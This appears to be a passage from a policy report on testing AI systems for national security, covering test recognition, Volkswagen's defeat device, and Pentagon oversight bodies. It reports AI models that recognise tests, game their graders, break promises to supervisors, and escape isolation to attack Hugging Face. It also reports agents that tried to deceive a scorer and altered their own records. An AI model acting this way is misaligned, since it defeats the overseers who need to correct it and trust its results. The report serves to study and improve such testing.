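These numbers are invented, and the 80 percent is the most doubtful. Auditors may be much better at finding objectives that engineers planted than ones that arose by accident, and nobody can measure how often they find the accidental ones without knowing which models have them. The method still lets a tester report something about steerability besides a list of tasks performed.

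Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) proposes addressing such concerns within the Pentagon's existing tests. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants developmental testers to give a model opportunities to disable its monitors, sabotage a task, do badly on purpose or lie about what it has done. Operational testers would repeat the trials in realistic settings, starting with unclassified information and low stakes, and send anything worrying back to developmental testing. Agencies would decide beforehand what results to expect, and contracts for prototypes could set acceptable failure rates.

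The proposal gives testers a way to count some signs of an unintended goal, which no Pentagon document described so far has done. But the idea of an acceptable failure rate is hard to apply to sabotage. If a model committed no sabotage in 299 trials, testers could conclude only that it probably does so less than 1 percent of the time. At three million questions a day, a 1 percent rate would mean 30,000 cases daily. Apollo Research concedes that finding no evidence of scheming does not prove its absence, so it also recommends testing whether the safeguards around a model would contain the harm if the first tests missed something.

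The government may have chosen its own methods by now. President Trump gave the defence secretary, working through the head of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, ending on 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. There was no sign of a public version in early December, but the agencies may still have met the deadline, because White House officials review the methods first and they are published only "where appropriate".

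The order gives modest grounds for expecting steerability to be among the qualities tested. Its passage on testing lists confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability as the qualities to assure. The White House memorandum mentions steerability again only as a subject for research. That fairly reflects the science, but agencies must already assure that the models they adopt were designed to be steerable.

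### The two bodies Congress created

Congress had meanwhile given the Pentagon two tasks of its own in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, passed in December 2025. Section 1533 creates a team, led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, to assess the models that the department uses. Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee to prepare for more advanced systems, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Basumallik and colleagues set out the deadlines:

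| Date | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Set up the steering committee |
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the assessment team |
| 31 January 2027 | Steering committee reports to Congress |
| 1 June 2027 | Team completes its standard assessment framework |
| 31 December 2027 | Steering committee ends |
| 1 January 2028 | Department completes assessments of its major AI systems |

The team's framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles, but Congress set no thresholds for them. Basumallik and colleagues find this understandable, since a threshold in a statute would soon be outdated, but they doubt the timetable can keep up with companies that release new models many times a year. A model the department adopted when the act passed could go two years without a required assessment.

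The team could look for unintended goals under the testing procedures or under the ethical principles, one of which covers unintended behaviour, but nothing in the section's requirements, as Basumallik and colleagues describe them, obliges it to. The requirement to set levels of assessment by the risk of the "ultimate use case" also discourages such a search. That requirement makes sense for ordinary errors, because a mistake in a maintenance summary usually matters less than a mistake in a list of targets. But if a model has learned to conceal its failures, a copy used for maintenance summaries has the same fault as a copy used for targeting, and it would be examined less thoroughly.

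The required assessments cover systems with at least 500 users a year in the department and exclude those used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. A planning model available to 40 officers at one headquarters could affect a whole campaign and still have too few users to require an assessment.

The steering committee has more freedom. It must forecast where the technology is going, study what rival countries are doing, and write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI and reducing its risks. Its strategy must include technical guardrails to keep appropriate decisions in human hands and prevent misuse. Both purposes concern what people do with AI, but the duty to reduce risks is broad enough to include goals a system might pursue on its own. Members could ask for research on steerability,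 or for trials like Apollo's, without new authority.

The committee's members may not have the time. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it, and both already have a role in approving autonomous weapons. The act provides no staff or budget and requires only quarterly meetings, so the committee might meet three or four times before its report is due. As of 30 June 2026, no public document showed that the committee existed. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth for a briefing on plans for the committee and suggested that it focus on competition with China.

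## What testing shows when a model can recognise the test

Testers of ordinary hardware can assume that a machine behaves the same in a test as in use. Volkswagen deliberately broke that assumption by selling diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test.

### The drive that exposed Volkswagen

In the standard test of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a car runs on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a set pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from inputs that included steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. In normal driving, the emissions controls were less effective, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which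 contribute to smog, at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

Manufacturers had to retest some cars after selling them, and EPA retested a few dozen a year in its own laboratory. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that neither programme gave any sign of a problem. EPA knew that manufacturers sometimes cheated, and in 1973 it had accused Volkswagen itself of using a "defeat device". But the cars would also have passed further tests of the kind that the software recognised.

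Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by taking cars out on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired them after reports that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted far more in use. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The team fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, compare the results with a legal limit of about 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre:

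| Car | In the state's laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km, about a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested there | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hills |

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst cars as Volkswagens.

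The road measurements worked because the car's software did not detect the test. It checked for the laboratory procedure, which road driving did not match because the driver steers and the traffic sets the speed. A person would have noticed the instruments at once, but the software did not check for them. The third car met the limit on most routes, so the roads alone could not explain the other two cars' results.

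Even a road test might have cleared Car B if it had been a short drive on flat highway with the cruise control on, because the car's emissions fell below the limit in those conditions. When regulators first asked about the emissions, Volkswagen blamed a software problem and offered a recall. This explanation was plausible because a hidden rule and an ordinary fault can produce the same readings.

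People wrote the rule that Volkswagen's cars used to detect emissions tests, and investigators eventually found it in the cars' computers. A language model could learn to recognise tests without anyone writing such a rule, and it might also recognise kinds of test it had never encountered.

### Two systems with the same perfect record

Suppose testers want to know which of two systems they have. System A fails 0.1 percent of the time, whether or not it is being tested. System B never fails when it recognises a test, but otherwise fails 20 percent of the time. Over 1,000 real uses, A would fail about once and B about 200 times.

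The system passes 299 trials in a row, which by the zero-failure formula supports a claim of 99 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence. The chance that A would do this is

0.999²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.741

B's chance depends on how often it recognises a test. If it recognises 95 percent of them, it misses 5 percent and fails a fifth of those, so its failure rate in tests is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Its chance of 299 passes is

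0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.050

Dividing 0.741 by this gives about 15, so the record favours A by 15 to 1. If B recognises 99.9 percent of tests, its failure rate in tests falls to 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, and its chance of 299 passes is

0.9998²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.942

That is higher than A's chance, so the same record now slightly favours B.

| Tests that B recognises | B's failure rate in tests | B's chance of 299 passes | What the record favours |
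|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 5% | A, by 15 to 1 |
| 99% | 0.2% | 55% | A, by 1.3 to 1 |
| 99.5% | 0.1% | 74% | Neither |
| 99.9% | 0.02% | 94% | B, by 1.3 to 1 |

More trials of the same kind make the last case worse. After 2,995 passes, the record favours B by about 11 to 1, because A would probably have failed at least once by then.

The testers see the same 299 passes in every row, so they need other evidence of how well the system recognises tests to tell which row they are in. Without it, the claim depends entirely on the assumption that a system behaves the same when tested as when used. The lack of that evidence doesn't make B likely. Testers who first thought A nine times as likely as B would end at 135 to 1 in the first row and about 7 to 1 in the last. In the last row, though, almost all their confidence comes from what they thought before the test.

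### How well models tell tests from use

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this ability in language models. They gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) built on that work with newer models and a better method. Its team included researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute.

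Li and colleagues assembled 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of real use, including coding sessions and ordinary chats. They showed a model one record at a time and asked whether it came from a test, using up to five differently worded questions. The share of "test" answers became the record's score. Their main measure is how often a model scores a randomly chosen test record above a randomly chosen real-use record, which would be 50 percent of the time if the model were guessing.

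The 12 models in the study scored between 76 and 89 percent. Needham's best result was 83 percent overall and 95 percent on records of models using tools for tasks, but the two studies used different material. The trend is clearer within each of the three companies with closed models, where the newest model did best. Anthropic's scores rose from 76 to 89 percent and OpenAI's from 78 to 83.

Li and colleagues describe several weaknesses in their method. The wording of the questions could change a model's score by up to 8 points. Transcripts written by Anthropic's models looked more like real use to every model that read them, so scores depend partly on which models wrote the transcripts. Asking about tests also prompts a model to think of them, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted. That limit holds only if the models answer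 honestly, which nobody has checked.

A figure of 89 percent is high enough to matter in the two-system calculation, because it measures something different from B's recognition rate. A model can catch more tests if it also mistakes more real use for tests. If the scores for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width, a model at 89 percent could recognise 99.9 percent of tests while mistaking about 91 percent of real use for tests. A system B with this ability would fail in a fifth of the remaining 9 percent, or about 1.8 percent of real uses. That is far below 20 percent but still about 18 times A's rate, and B's test record would look better than A's.

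Developers have begun to report test recognition in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model. Claude Haiku 4.5's card, which Willison (2025) quotes, covers staged scenarios in which the model could commit blackmail and other crimes. Anthropic withheld the full results because the model often wrote that it was in a test, and the company did not trust the model's behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real case.

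The clearest statement is in the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic found that the model mentioned tests much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. It found only "modest behavioral effects" from this recognition so far. System B's 20 percent failure rate is invented, and nothing in the card suggests that Sonnet 5 behaves like B. But the findings mean that testers can no longer take the fourth assumption for granted with such a model.

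### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

Recognising a test is harmless if the system behaves the same way regardless. Reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to behave differently, because rewards depend on the scores of a grader, usually an automated one. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever the grader will score highly. Like the drone's two possible goals, these earn the same scores as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

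Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

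Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The researchers counted broken promises in about 300 trials per condition:

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. It looks much more honest than the early version in the right-hand column, and a tester who saw only that column would have thought training had improved it.

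The researchers checked their method on models trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but did poorly with a model trained to please users. Across 14 coding tests, o3 also favoured the grader's preferences more as training went on, even for trivial choices such as quotation marks. The increase was clear on some tests and doubtful on others.

These were unfinished models with planted beliefs, so the percentages don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. But the results are good evidence that this kind of training can make a model more responsive to its grader.

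### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a large cybersecurity test in which each AI agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reports these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave METR's investigators access to the agents' records.

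The investigators concluded that the agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test scored them, rather than for the answers. The agents had read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would check their methods as well as their results. They put much of their effort into trying to deceive such a scorer, but OpenAI did not check their methods.

Volkswagen's cars behaved better when they recognised a test, but these agents behaved worse. The agents' instructions specified which weakness to use, and their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Recognising a test can therefore make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in use, so a tester who knows only that a system recognised the test can't tell in which direction to correct the result.

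The evidence has limits. METR inferred the motive largely from what the agents wrote as they worked, which may not reflect everything that influenced them. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls a research prototype not intended for release. About 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards switched off for the test.

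OpenAI then built a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that a model only pretending to be aligned could pass such tests too. That is true, but it applies to any perfect score. The result rules out a model that oversteps as openly as its predecessor, but cannot distinguish System A from a System B that recognises nearly every test. OpenAI concedes much of this in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which states that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on test recognition.

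In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests.

All this evidence comes from language models rather than fielded weapons. A program that only labels trucks has no obvious way to behave differently on a test range than on a battlefield, even if its images show where it is. The evidence matters more for the general-purpose models that the Pentagon is buying, and it would matter for a drone if such a model chose the drone's actions.

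### Tests that look like use

EPA responded to the Volkswagen case by telling manufacturers that it might add tests to look for defeat devices. A manufacturer can't easily write software to recognise a procedure it has never seen. A military could similarly hide trials among ordinary work, for example by sending an artillery unit's planning model one unmarked test request among a day's real ones.

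Only trials that System B fails to recognise can distinguish it from A, but a few of these provide strong evidence. Thirteen without a failure favour A by about 18 to 1, which is slightly better than 299 trials of which B recognises 95 percent. Testers also don't need to disguise their tests perfectly, since a test that B recognised 95 percent of the time would still be much more useful than one it recognised 99.9 percent of the time. They could use a tool like Li and colleagues' to find which tests are easiest to recognise, and put less weight on a pass in those.

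Testers often cannot safely create the situations they most need to imitate. A test range has boundaries and safety officers, and nobody lives there. The army could build a dummy substation to test its radar-hunting drone, but it could not connect the substation to a real town, and a capable enough system might notice. Anthropic had the same problem with its blackmail scenarios. Models are also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a disguise that works on this year's model may fail on next year's.

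### Monitoring after fielding

System B's failures would soon show up in real use. It fails one time in five, so it has an 89 percent chance of failing at least once in the first ten uses. Monitoring real use also removes the need to disguise a test.

OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, which its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says comes at "significant compute cost". The overview also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because its written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Records also help only once someone looks at them, and OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

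Weapons pose a further problem. People put a chatbot to real use from the day it is released, but a drone may spend years in storage, and all its peacetime flights are tests or exercises. Its first real use may be on the first night of a war, when a failure would do the most harm. A model that had learned to do what graders reward might behave well only while it was monitored, and monitoring would stop if jamming cut the drone's link to its operators.

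### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internal activity that it recognises a test, even when the model writes nothing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes where neither the instructions nor the model mentioned grading.

Testers could also interfere with a model's recognition of the test. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers strengthened or weakened the internal signals associated with this recognition, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. In principle, testers could tell the two systems apart by running the same trials twice, once normally and once with the signal suppressed. A would do equally well both times, while B would start to fail when the signal was suppressed.

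Testers may suppress only part of the signal, or damage something else along with it. If the model then does worse, they must work out whether they have revealed its usual behaviour or just impaired it. If nothing changes, they may have missed the signal. They also need access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't normally have for leading commercial models.

### The system as a possible adversary

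Congress barred contractors from judging their own weapons because they had an interest in the result. Testers could take similar precautions against the AI system itself by hiding the scoring method from it, storing the records of its actions where it can't change them, and never letting it mark its own work. METR's investigation gives a practical reason to protect the records. The agents had altered parts of about 7 percent of the records the investigators read, though only in small trials that were easy to spot.

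The third precaution is already hard to follow. METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about and described their conduct too charitably.

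Outside evaluators also still depend on the developer for information. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its assessment of GPT-5, in which METR used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, but this confidence rested partly on OpenAI's account of its own model.

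Treating the system as an adversary also has limits. The law can keep a contractor's employees away from an operational test, but the system being tested has to be present. Testers can limit the harm it could do and avoid relying on what it reports. They still can't estimate a failure rate from its good behaviour, because a cautious adversary would behave well too.
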